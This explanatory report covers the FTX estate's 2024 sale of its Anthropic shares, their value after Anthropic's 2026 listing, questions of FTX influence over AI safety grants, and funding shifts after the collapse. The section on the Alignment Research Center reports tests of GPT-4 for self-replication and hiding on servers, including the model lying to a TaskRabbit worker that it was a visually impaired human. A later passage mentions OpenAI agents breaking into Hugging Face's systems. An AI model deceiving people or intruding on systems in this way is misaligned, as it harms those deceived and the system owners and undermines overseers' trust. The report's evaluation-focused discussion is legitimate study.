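The estate paused its first attempt to sell the stake in June 2023, after bidders had spent months on due diligence, CoinDesk (2024) reported. The pause turned out well for creditors, because Anthropic's valuation had tripled to $15 billion by February 2024 and a sale in mid-2023 would probably have raised much less.

In early February 2024, the estate asked John Dorsey, the Delaware bankruptcy judge overseeing the FTX case, for permission to try again to sell the shares. A bankrupt company normally needs a judge's approval for each major sale, after giving creditors notice. The estate asked him to approve a general procedure instead, so it could sell the shares in several parts, at auction or privately, without a new motion each time. Its lawyers wrote that the market for young AI companies "can be volatile" and that they might have little time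 to sell while demand was high, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

The lawyers also kept their reference price secret. Coinlive reported that they thought publishing it could discourage better offers. This is ordinary caution, since a buyer who knows the seller will accept $25 a share has little reason to offer $30.

The estate planned to work with Anthropic on the sale and to wait for suitable moments after the company's "capital raising efforts", according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. Waiting would let the estate see what investors were willing to pay in a new funding round. The estate also needed Anthropic's consent to each transfer, which may have reduced competition for the shares, but a buyer would have faced similar limits with most private companies.

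### The customers' objection

On 5 February Dorsey shortened the usual notice period, which left creditors until 16 February to object. On the last day, Kavuri and the three other customers who had attached Easton's testimony to their filing asked Dorsey to reject the motion. They had sued the estate on 31 January, asking the court to declare that customers still owned everything they had deposited with FTX.com.

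The customers' argument started from FTX's terms of service, under which they kept title to the digital assets in their accounts. If the deposits belonged to customers, Bankman-Fried had bought the Anthropic shares with their property. The customers therefore claimed a constructive trust, a court's finding that property in one party's name belongs in fairness to another. The Bankruptcy Code allows an estate to sell only its own property. If an asset is in the debtor's name but someone else is entitled to its benefit, that person's interest is not part of the estate.

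A customer could recover much more as an owner than as a creditor. Suppose a thief takes $100 from a customer and uses it to buy a share that rises to $300. As a creditor, the customer can claim $100, perhaps with interest, but as the owner under a constructive trust, they can claim the share itself, worth $300.

The customers had good evidence for part of this argument, because Easton had traced the full $500 million to deposits. But he had traced it to FTX's customers as a group, not to these four people. A trust for all FTX.com customers would also have put them ahead of other creditors, such as the firms that had lent money to Alameda. Dorsey would have had to decide whether one group of victims should receive an asset that had risen in value while the others divided what remained.

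Kavuri and colleagues also objected that the estate could sell the shares privately without telling customers beforehand or disclosing the buyer or the price. They argued that this would deprive them of a right to make a credit bid, in which a creditor with a claim on a particular asset pays for it by giving up some of the debt. For example, customers with a $50 million claim on the shares could bid $50 million without any cash. The right would have been hard to use, because a court would first have had to recognise their claim on the shares, and many customers would have had to bid together for a stake worth more than $1 billion.

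They did not want to block a sale that would raise the most money. They asked Dorsey, if he allowed the sale, to require advance notice, let them make a credit bid, and order the estate to keep the proceeds in a separate account.

Dorsey heard the motion on 22 February. David Adler, a lawyer for the customers, again raised their concerns, and the estate resolved them by adding wording about creditors' rights to the proposed order, though it did not agree to a separate account. The estate's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, told Dorsey that it was selling everything and "putting the money in the bank", where the proceeds would mix with money from other assets. Dietderich saw no difference between the customers' rights to the Anthropic shares and their rights to anything else the estate was selling. Dorsey called the order "appropriate" and approved it, and the written order followed on 29 February.

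The compromise preserved the customers' legal argument but removed most of its potential value. The order let the estate sell the shares free of other people's claims, so a buyer did not have to worry that FTX's customers would later ask for them back. Once the shares were sold, the customers could at best win a larger part of the proceeds, and they could no longer benefit if the shares rose in value.

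### Who bought the shares

On 22 March 2024 the estate filed agreements to sell about 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment Company, owned by the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, agreed to buy more than half of those shares (16,664,167) for $500 million, as CoinDesk (2024) reported from the court filings. Alameda had paid the same amount for the entire stake two years earlier.

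Other buyers included Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, and the Ford Foundation, a large American charity. Funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million shares for more than $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Creditors had until 1 April to object.

On 31 May, the estate filed agreements to sell its remaining shares for $452.2 million. The largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, spent $135 million, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024). More than 20 other funds bought the rest. The two groups of sales raised $1.336 billion in total, a profit of $836 million on the original $500 million investment. This is close to the $800 million in BeInCrypto's headline.

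The table shows what the buyers paid and what their shares would have been worth at the close on 19 November 2026 if they had kept them all. The figures for the unnamed buyers and some of the smaller share counts come from dividing the payments by the price of about $30 a share.

| Buyer | Agreement filed | Shares bought | Price paid | Value on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC (Mubadala) | March 2024 | 16.7 million | $500 million | $16.2 billion |
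| Jane Street | March 2024 | 3.3 million | $100 million | $3.2 billion |
| Fidelity funds | March 2024 | 1.5 million | $44 million | $1.4 billion |
| Other March buyers, including the Ford Foundation | March 2024 | 8.0 million | $240 million | $7.8 billion |
| G Squared | May 2024 | 4.5 million | $135 million | $4.4 billion |
| Other May buyers | May 2024 | 10.6 million | $317 million | $10.3 billion |
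| All buyers | | 44.5 million | $1.336 billion | $43.3 billion |

Court filings show that Jane Street paid about $100 million for its shares, or 7.5% of the total price of the stake. Grigera Naón wrote in Fortune that the firm spent $1.34 billion, and the magazine predicted a $35 billion windfall for the firm in the article's headline, but both figures are for the whole stake.

### How the stake came to be worth $43.3 billion

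The estate owned 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock, according to Huxiu. Multiplying these by Anthropic's closing price of $97.17 on 19 November gives only $4.3 billion, a tenth of the usual figure. The difference comes from a stock split, which replaces each share with several new ones. Shareholders still own the same fraction of the company, and each new share is worth proportionately less.

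Anthropic split its Class A and Class N common stock ten for one on 17 September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a Chinese newswire item. FTX held preferred stock, which usually converts into common stock when a company goes public, on terms that normally adjust for any split. Each share the estate sold should therefore correspond to ten of the shares now on the market, for a total of about 445.4 million.

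| Date | Price per original share | Value of the whole stake |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022, Series B | $11.23 | $500 million |
| March to May 2024, the estate's sales | $30.00 | $1.336 billion |
| November 2026, proposed offering price | $700 to $780 | $31.2 billion to $34.7 billion |
| 19 November 2026, first-day close | $971.70 | $43.28 billion |

The proposed price comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gives a range of $70 to $78 per new share. The last row agrees with the $43.28 billion in Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-generated news article. On these figures, the shares rose about 32-fold after the estate sold them.

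Some published estimates are much higher. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied the estate's 7.84% share of Anthropic in early 2024 by a $1.5 trillion valuation that investors were discussing in October 2026. EconoTimes acknowledged that its figure did not allow for later dilution. Another estimate, of $75 billion, uses the same method with a valuation of roughly $960 billion.

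Anthropic raised far more money after early 2024 by issuing new shares, which would have greatly diluted FTX's stake. At $78 a share, the top of the proposed price range, the company would be worth roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. FTX's 445.4 million shares would be about 2.5% of the total. At EconoTimes' $1.5 trillion valuation, that would be worth about $37 billion, less than a third of its estimate.

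The estate could have stayed at 7.84% only by buying more shares each time Anthropic raised money. That would have cost billions of dollars, and managers whose job was to repay creditors could hardly have justified it.

Even $43.3 billion is a value on paper. Anthropic's offering was 825 million shares, of which existing shareholders were selling only about 23.6 million. FTX's holding would have been more than half the size of the whole offering. Selling that many shares in one day would have pushed down the price, and early shareholders usually cannot sell freely until some months after a listing.

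### Bankman-Fried's complaint

Grigera Naón reported that Bankman-Fried, in a New York Times interview published shortly before the listing, criticised the managers who took over FTX and expressed frustration that they had sold the shares. A month earlier he had spoken to The Economist from prison, in an interview that the Hindustan Times ran as *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026). His complaint about the sale follows from his defence at trial, that FTX was short of cash but still had valuable investments. The Anthropic shares alone would now be worth nearly four times the $11.3 billion that FTX owed its customers in June 2022, by Easton's figures.

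The case that the estate sold too early does not rest only on hindsight. The estate had asked Dorsey for permission to sell "at different times", yet it agreed to sell all its shares within ten weeks and at almost the same price. By then it already expected to repay customers in full. If it had kept the last third of the shares, it would have gone without $452 million for a while, but those 15 million shares would have been worth about $14.6 billion in November 2026.

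An investor could have thought the shares were cheap without being certain that Anthropic would succeed. Suppose an investor in 2024 saw a 5% chance that a $30 share would rise to $971.70 and a 95% chance that it would become worthless. The share's expected value would be about $49, well above the selling price, so someone who cared only about expected value should have kept it.

### Why the managers sold

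Bankman-Fried's comparison assumes that somebody could have kept the shares for four years after FTX failed. He almost certainly could not have. In November 2022 customers wanted billions of dollars immediately, and he would have had to offer the Anthropic stake to any buyer he could find in a panic. The bankruptcy filing stopped the withdrawals, which gave the new managers sixteen months to wait for a better price. They sold for far more than Alameda had paid.

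The managers also had to consider the risk of a loss, not just the average outcome. FTX's customers had already waited more than a year for their savings, and the managers had a duty to use the estate's property for creditors' benefit. In February 2024 the estate had $6.4 billion in cash, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024), so the Anthropic shares made up more than a sixth of the combined value of the cash and shares. A fund such as Mubadala could afford to lose its $500 million because it owned many other investments, but a customer with most of their savings on FTX could not easily absorb a loss.

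Customers also might not have received the gains from keeping the stake, because the estate owed them fixed sums in dollars. Any money left after the estate had repaid creditors with interest would normally go to FTX's shareholders, and Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest. But customers might have lost part of their repayment if Anthropic had failed, so the managers would have been risking customers' money partly for other people's benefit. This is a better defence of the sale than the claim that $30 was a generous price.

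But it depends on treating the customers as creditors, which Kavuri and colleagues disputed. If the customers had owned the shares, they would have carried the risk and received the gain, and they might reasonably have chosen to keep some of them. The estate could perhaps have set up a trust for customers who preferred a share in Anthropic to cash, but it would have had to settle the ownership dispute first, and it would have needed Anthropic's cooperation and a fair way to offer the choice to a very large number of people.

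The information available in early 2024 did not clearly suggest that Anthropic's value would rise, either. In October 2023 Anthropic was seeking money at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, as the US government noted in its letter to Kaplan. Bloomberg reported talks at $18.4 billion by the end of the year, and the valuation reported in February 2024 was $15 billion. These figures came from different stages of negotiation, so they do not prove that Anthropic was losing value. But they gave the managers no reason to expect that the shares would be worth 32 times as much in less than three years, which required the price to rise almost fourfold every year.

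At $30 a share, the estate's 7.84% stake implied a value of about $17 billion for Anthropic. That lies between the two most recent valuations, so the estate does not seem to have sold the shares for far less than they were worth at the time. More than 40 buyers, many of them professional investors, took part in the two groups of sales. If the eventual rise had been easy to foresee, competition among them should have pushed the price much higher.

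A fair judgement also has to include the assets that later fell in price. In the same spring, the estate sold a large amount of the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL) at a steep discount to the market price. Fortune (2024) reported that the sale angered some creditors. SOL traded at about $178 in April 2024 and at $68.50 on 20 November 2026, according to Basis Desk. The discount makes it hard to tell whether the estate came out ahead on that sale, but a general policy of waiting would have exposed creditors to a fall of about 60% in one of FTX's main holdings.

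Given what was known in 2024, selling most of the Anthropic stake was reasonable. It is less clear that the estate needed to sell the last third so soon, since it already expected to repay customers in full. But that forecast could have been wrong, and if the managers had kept the shares, they would have had to explain to customers why they were holding stock in one private company instead of paying them.

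### Did the shares' value matter to Bankman-Fried's guilt?

On 8 October 2023, shortly after the criminal trial began, prosecutors asked Kaplan to stop the defence from telling the jury what the Anthropic shares were now worth. News of Anthropic's latest fundraising had led to reports that FTX's customers might recover more than expected, and prosecutors thought the defence would use this to suggest that nobody had really lost anything.

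Their main argument, which the appeals court later accepted, was that the fraud was complete as soon as Bankman-Fried misused customers' money. In *United States v. Sindona* (1980), an appeals court had held that later repayment "is not material and could not be a defense". The same principle applies to a cashier who secretly takes $1,000 from the till, bets it on a horse and wins. The cashier can put the money back, but still took it without permission and risked the employer's money. Kaplan had ruled in June 2023 that it made no legal difference whether Bankman-Fried intended to repay the money.

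Prosecutors also argued that the evidence would distract the jury. To judge whether the shares could repay customers in full, jurors would have needed to value every asset in the bankruptcy and compare the total with what FTX owed. The shares' valuation rested on investors' guesses about future growth. Prosecutors pointed out that investors had also valued FTX highly, and its shares were by then worthless.

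The defence had a reasonable concern about fairness. Prosecutors were going to show the jury that billions of dollars were missing and that FTX had gone bankrupt as a result. Jurors who heard nothing about the investments might assume that customers would never get their money back. In an earlier motion, the defence had argued that it should be able to respond to evidence about the bankruptcy. Prosecutors replied that they would describe the missing money but would not offer evidence about how much victims would ultimately lose.

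Kaplan did not let Bankman-Fried use the success of his investments as a defence. Even if he had, the Anthropic shares would have helped Bankman-Fried less in 2023 than their present value suggests. At $30 billion, the highest valuation then under discussion, a 7.84% stake would have been worth about $2.4 billion, whereas about $9 billion of customers' money had been missing in June 2022.

### Who gained and who lost

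The buyers gained the most, although some may have sold before the listing for much less than the November 2026 price. They also took on a risk that the estate's creditors no longer had to bear.

The sale added $1.336 billion to the money available to repay customers. Dorsey approved the repayment plan on 7 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024). The plan provided for full repayment, which is unusual after a fraud on this scale. FTX's shareholders also stood to receive part of up to $1 billion in assets that the authorities had seized.

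"Full repayment" was based on petition-date values, as Dorsey had ruled in January 2024, so customers with SOL had the same complaint as those with bitcoin. One SOL was worth $16 on the petition date, so a customer with 100 SOL had a claim for $1,600. Buying the same coins would have cost nearly $17,800 in April 2024 and still $6,850 in November 2026, after SOL's price had fallen.

This customer's dollar claim did not grow with the price of the missing coins or with the value of the Anthropic shares that Alameda had bought with customers' deposits.

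## Did owning the shares give FTX influence over safety research?

No public evidence shows that FTX used its grants to steer AI safety research in Anthropic's favour. Bankman-Fried had a financial reason to try and, as the Future Fund's main donor, some power to do it. But the fund lasted less than nine months, and outsiders chose most of its AI grants. The Alignment Research Center, the grantee that tested Anthropic's models, published its results four months after FTX failed.

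### The incentive

A conflict of interest is a clash between someone's private interests and their duties. Open Philanthropy's written policy covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, including possible gains to family and other close relations. By that standard, a conflict can exist even if everyone behaves well, because the people affected by a decision need a reason to trust it.

Bankman-Fried's companies owned about 13.5% of Anthropic while paying researchers whose work could raise or lower the value of that stake. A new method for making chatbots safer might help Anthropic sell its products. A test showing that its models were dangerous might drive customers away, and a similar finding about an OpenAI model might send customers to Anthropic. A funder who cared only about the shares would have wanted researchers to test Anthropic's models less harshly than its competitors' models.

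The shares were worth far more than the grants. A 6.4% rise in Anthropic's value would have added $32 million to a $500 million stake, roughly the total that the Future Fund committed to AI safety. The Alignment Research Center's $1.25 million grant was 0.25% of the stake. A small change in Anthropic's reputation could therefore have affected FTX's finances more than the cost of a grant.

This incentive was mainly Bankman-Fried's, and it existed from the fund's first day because Alameda had signed its contract with Anthropic four months earlier. Nothing public suggests that Beckstead or his staff owned Anthropic shares, so they would have felt the pressure only through Bankman-Fried, who could have told them what he wanted or stopped financing the fund.

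### What the Future Fund disclosed

Anthropic had publicly announced the investment, so any AI safety researcher who followed the news could have known that the Future Fund's donor had a stake in the company.

The Future Fund checked regrantors' recommendations for conflicts of interest, which would catch a regrantor who recommended a close friend but would not deal with the donor's own investments. The fund does not appear to have published a policy covering the Anthropic shares or mentioned them alongside its AI grants. It could have disclosed them in a sentence on its grants page and kept Bankman-Fried out of decisions about anyone who evaluated AI companies. If it had private rules of this kind, they have not become public.

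Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had a similar conflict and handled it more openly. He publicly disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. The conflict remained, but readers of his views on AI companies could take it into account.

### Choosing the grantees

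The simplest way to influence a field is to pay the people whose work suits the funder. Bankman-Fried would have found this difficult at the Future Fund because regrantors chose most of the AI grants. But the staff could reject a recommendation, and regrantors had some reason to please the staff because regrantors' pay depended partly on the quality of their grants.

Most of the known projects had little to do with the success of any one developer. A mathematician's work on alignment theory or a survey of experts' forecasts would affect Anthropic and OpenAI about equally. The main exceptions would be tests of particular companies' models and research on the kind of product Anthropic was building. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, the fund devoted $6 million to safety problems in large language models, such as producing misinformation. That was about a fifth of its AI safety money.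 Such work might have embarrassed Anthropic or given it useful techniques, but there is no sign that the fund chose projects for either reason.

Evidence of bias would be hard to find, though. The regrantors' names are private, so outsiders cannot check whether any worked for Anthropic. If the fund had avoided funding Anthropic's critics, the applications it rejected would be better evidence of this than the grants it published.

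### Pressure and self-censorship

No grantee has publicly said that FTX asked for a change to a finding or tried to stop its publication. No known grant agreement gave the fund a right to approve research before publication.

A researcher hoping for a second grant might also have avoided criticising Anthropic, even if FTX never asked for this. Nobody seems to have surveyed the Future Fund's grantees about it. They had limited opportunity to hold back criticism, because the fund closed before most of them would have needed a renewal and Anthropic had not yet released Claude. A researcher could still have criticised the company for building larger models at all.

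Pressure on safety researchers from AI companies is better documented than influence from FTX's shares. One safety researcher who had worked at a developer said they felt able to share criticism of AI companies only with a few trusted people, mainly because of confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over people in the field. A funder with shares in a developer might add to that pressure, which exists even without such a funder.

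### Friendships and later jobs

Many of the people involved already knew each other. Karnofsky, whom Anthropic later hired, had been Dario Amodei's roommate, according to Fortune (2025). Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and reportedly shared a house with both men. Christiano and Amodei had also advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

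These ties are older than FTX's investment, which makes FTX's influence harder to isolate. If Christiano's centre had treated Anthropic unusually gently, the cause could have been a grant from one of Anthropic's shareholders, but it could as easily have been friendship or an honest belief that Anthropic was more careful than its competitors.

At least two of the Future Fund's staff later worked for AI developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, in 2023. Avital Balwit went to Anthropic and became Dario Amodei's chief of staff. Balwit's move is more relevant, because a grantmaker who hopes for a job at a company has a personal reason to help it. But both moves came after the fund had closed, and there is no evidence that Anthropic and Balwit discussed a job while the fund was making grants. People with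 experience of AI policy and safety had few employers to choose from, so some of the staff would probably have joined AI developers even if FTX had owned no shares in Anthropic.

### Votes at Anthropic

FTX could also have influenced safety research through Anthropic, which employed many safety researchers. Dario Amodei said that Bankman-Fried's shares carried no votes, and Brian Israel, a lawyer for the company, later said the same of all Series B shares. A large investor without a vote can still lobby the chief executive, who may later want more money from the investor. There is no public evidence that Bankman-Fried tried to direct Anthropic's research this way.

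Sam Bankman-Fried's investment let Anthropic do more research. That gave its staff more influence over the direction of safety research, but it did not give him control over what they studied.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center is the best test of whether owning the shares gave FTX influence over safety research, because the center took FTX's money and evaluated models from both Anthropic and its main competitor.

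| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Christiano founds the centre. |
| 2022, before FTX's collapse | The FTX Foundation gives it $1.25 million. |
| 2022 | Beth Barnes joins from OpenAI to start an evaluation team. |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy. |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy awards the centre $1.25 million over two years. |
| By the end of 2022 | The centre sets the FTX money aside. |
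| 17 March 2023 | The team publishes an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. |
| December 2023 | The team becomes METR, an independent nonprofit. |
| 2024 | The centre reports that it has returned the grant. |

When the evaluation team published its account of the tests in March 2023, the centre still had FTX's grant money but had decided months earlier not to spend it. The team may have begun its work before FTX failed in 2022. The centre had spent a small part of the grant by then, and it has not said whether any of that went to the team.

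Bankman-Fried had lost control of the shares and the foundation by the time of publication, so he could neither reward nor punish the centre. The bankruptcy estate owned the Anthropic stake and stood to gain from a good result for Claude, but nothing suggests that its managers were interested in the tests.

The team had tested whether GPT-4 could make plans, copy itself, acquire resources, stay hidden on a server and carry out phishing attacks, which trick people into revealing passwords. In one test, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model pretended to be a person with poor eyesight. The centre concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it had tested did not appear able to spread on their own and become hard to shut down.

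The centre therefore gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same reassuring verdict, which counts slightly against the idea that it favoured Anthropic. This evidence is weak because the models of early 2023 were probably so limited that an honest test and a biased one would have given the same result.

The AI companies, by contrast, had clear power over this work. METR later said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that the tests were informal pilots and should not be called audits. The team worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. OpenAI did not give it the final version of GPT-4 or let it fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). OpenAI itself wrote that a reliable judgement would need both.

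The centre replaced FTX's grant with one from Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. The new backer therefore also had a financial interest in the company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have had a similar connection through Jaan Tallinn's shares.

### METR's independence today

METR now has stricter funding rules than most grantees had in 2022. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones. Its supporters include individuals from Jane Street, the trading firm that bought Anthropic shares from the FTX estate, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These connections are looser than Bankman-Fried's was, and METR says its reports disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. But they show how hard it is to find large AI safety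 donors with no link to an AI company's shares.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The Alignment Research Center would have met that standard in 2022, because its donor's companies owned the shares. A rule meant to prevent that situation would also have to cover equity held by an evaluator's main funders.

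METR still depends on developers for access. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations, beginning with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Developers cooperated in 12, and the other three covered Chinese models. METR accepts no payment for the work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company that disliked its conclusions could withdraw both.

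The terms of that access have improved since the confidential pilots of 2023, though developers still control much of what the public sees. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, without altering their conclusions.

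The following month METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions and to tell readers that they rested partly on redacted material. The team could not have done that in 2023, though readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

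New money from AI companies' shares will make such conflicts more common. Anthropic's employees have said they will give away billions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and some of that could go to groups that study Anthropic. One case already resembles FTX's position. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. An early investor in Anthropic was therefore the main funder of a group investigating Anthropic's largest competitor. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's findings, but OpenAI's customers might reasonably want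 to know about it.

### One aim or two interests?

Critics can argue that FTX influenced safety research even if Bankman-Fried never gave secret orders. Donors who think a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does are likely to invest in Anthropic and to fund researchers who agree with them. People who think nobody should build it yet would then find it harder to get money. Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn were among the largest donors to AI safety, and all three invested in Anthropic early, which also gave them a financial reason not to change their minds.

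Some critics within effective altruism also argue that Anthropic's founders had already sped up AI development by building GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. If they are right, the safety field needed donors who were free to oppose Anthropic, and it had very few.

Defenders answer that the investment and the grants served the same aim. Anthropic promised to study safety, and Bankman-Fried had presented his fortune as money to give away, so gains on the shares could have paid for more researchers. Another early investor in Anthropic has argued that critics wrongly assume powerful AI would not arrive without such investments, but has accepted that the criticism has some merit.

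This plausibly explains why someone might honestly have wanted both to invest in Anthropic and to fund safety research. The conflict of interest remains, because a donor who expects Anthropic's shares to pay for future grants has a charitable reason, as well as a selfish one, to worry about research that would lower the share price. The critics' argument about which views attract money is more convincing than the suspicion that FTX interfered with findings, but it applies at least as much to Moskovitz and Tallinn, who funded the field for far longer.

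The Future Fund's internal records could settle much of the question about FTX, especially the rejected applications, the regrantors' names and employers, and any messages between Bankman-Fried and Beckstead about AI grants. If the fund repeatedly turned down Anthropic's critics while funding similar proposals about OpenAI, that would support the charge of bias. Records showing that Bankman-Fried stayed out of AI grants would support the defenders, though they would not rule out self-censorship.

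Researchers could look for self-censorship in the grantees' published work. If grantees had held back criticism of Anthropic in the hope of more FTX money, their criticism should have increased after FTX collapsed in November 2022, and by more than criticism from similar researchers who never had a grant. The comparison would need care because Anthropic released Claude a few months later, which gave both groups much more to criticise.

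## What did the collapse show about depending on one funder?

FTX's collapse removed a donor that had promised about $32 million to AI safety in half a year. Other donors replaced most of that sum in 2023, but the new money came with different rules and often went to different people. The field still depends on one large donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which supplied about 57% of the AI safety grants that McAleese counted for 2024.

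### Funding before and after the collapse

The Future Fund promised more than it paid. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* cites one unnamed person familiar with the fund, who said about $90 million of its grants would never reach the recipients. That figure covers grants to every cause and is more than half of the $160 million the fund had committed by September 2022. If AI grants went unpaid at the same rate, researchers received about $14 million of the $32 million promised and lost about $18 million.

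The later figures in the table come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which McAleese updated in January 2025. The 2022 figure for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund comes from an earlier version.

| Source of AI safety grants | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | $32 million promised | None | None |
| Open Philanthropy | No stated total | $46 million | $63.6 million |
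| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No stated total | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| US National Science Foundation | None | $10 million planned | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | None | None | $9.9 million |
| Other donors | No stated total | No stated total | $10.5 million |

Tallinn's fund gave about $23 million more in 2023 than in 2022. That is less than the Future Fund had promised but probably more than it had paid. AI safety grants from Tallinn's fund then fell by more than half in 2024. By then Open Philanthropy was giving more, and the US government and OpenAI had added about $20 million. This comparison leaves out any change in Open Philanthropy's giving between 2022 and 2023, which could be large.

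The loss of expected money was much greater. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that expected funding for long-term causes fell by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Nobody can check this figure, since it depends on how much Bankman-Fried would have given if his companies had been sound.

### Emergency grants

Researchers lost FTX as a donor just as Open Philanthropy, another large donor, paused most of its new commitments to long-term causes in November 2022. The pause allowed exceptions for urgent and unusually strong proposals. It ended after about a month and a half, according to Karnofsky (2023), *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

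Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from the Future Fund's grantees in AI, pandemic prevention and effective altruism. They could apply if the fund had not paid them in full, or if they wanted to set aside money they had received. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within six weeks, and sooner in urgent cases. It applied its usual cost-effectiveness test, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants.

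It did not plan to insure grantees against clawbacks. A commenter on the announcement explained that doing so could encourage lawsuits, because an estate has little reason to sue a graduate student with no savings but a good reason if a rich foundation has promised to pay.

Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 in grants to help individual grantees change careers. It listed grants to organisations separately, so the whole programme cost more.

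Tallinn responded by doubling the budgets for "speculation grants", which volunteers can approve quickly between the regular rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund said that about 20 volunteers then had roughly $10 million to give, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Later totals suggest that the fund gave more overall, although a commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation (rapid) grant budgets* thought it was only bringing forward money from its next regular round. The fund's announcement of its first 2023 round estimated about $10 million for all causes, and it then spent about $13 million on AI safety alone.

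Only charities and projects legally hosted by a charity could apply to Tallinn's fund, which excluded most of the individuals the Future Fund's regrantors had supported. The Long-Term Future Fund supported individuals, with a median AI safety grant of $25,000, but in 2023 it was about $450,000 a month short of the money it needed.

Nobody seems to have counted the projects that closed or shrank. Bloomberg tried to contact roughly 200 grantees soon after the collapse, and many declined an interview or did not reply. The known cases, such as the Cambridge student who dropped out, show that some people lost their work, but not how many.

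### Four kinds of damage

Sudden loss of income is the most obvious danger. Salaries and rent are due every month, while a new grant takes weeks or months to arrange. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy generally tries to give organisations time to plan when it ends its support, but the Future Fund's grantees had no notice.

A donor's bankruptcy can also leave grantees in debt, because the estate can reclaim grants they have already spent. The organisations that relied most on the donor face the largest claims and have also lost the most income.

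Damage to reputation can reach organisations that never took the donor's money. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that effective altruism's standing suffered after Bankman-Fried's conviction, though its ideas have since regained ground among technology workers. Lost donations are hard to measure because people who decide not to give rarely explain why. The effect on recruitment is easier to see. Robinson (2024), who headed Effective Ventures' American charity, writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that it could not find a suitable new head. Robinson described senior jobs there as stressful and open to public criticism. Candidates could not see the confidential legal information they needed to judge the risks, and the charity was closing anyway.

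People hire staff and leave jobs when they expect funding, which can do harm if the money never arrives. The Future Fund had talked of spending up to $1 billion in a year. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy had aimed to triple its 2021 grantmaking by 2025, but its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell.

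Open Philanthropy responded by ranking its recent grants and raising its standard for new ones. Karnofsky estimated that about 55% of its long-term grantmaking over the previous 18 months, by dollar value, would have met the new standard, with a range of 40% to 70% depending on how strictly staff applied it. He did not think the remaining grants had been bad. More projects were competing for less money, so an organisation that had never received money from FTX could lose its funding because FTX had failed.

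Cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell in the same year, so having two very large donors protected the field less than it might have seemed to in 2021.

### A budget with one large donor

Suppose a research organisation spends $100,000 a month. One donor supplies $60,000 and several others supply the rest. The organisation has $400,000 in reserve, enough for four months. After eight months, the large donor has paid $480,000. It then goes bankrupt, and its estate asks for the money back.

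For the settlement, the table uses Lightcone's terms: about 43% of the grants, plus 15% in legal fees.

| Situation | Reserves left | Monthly shortfall | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
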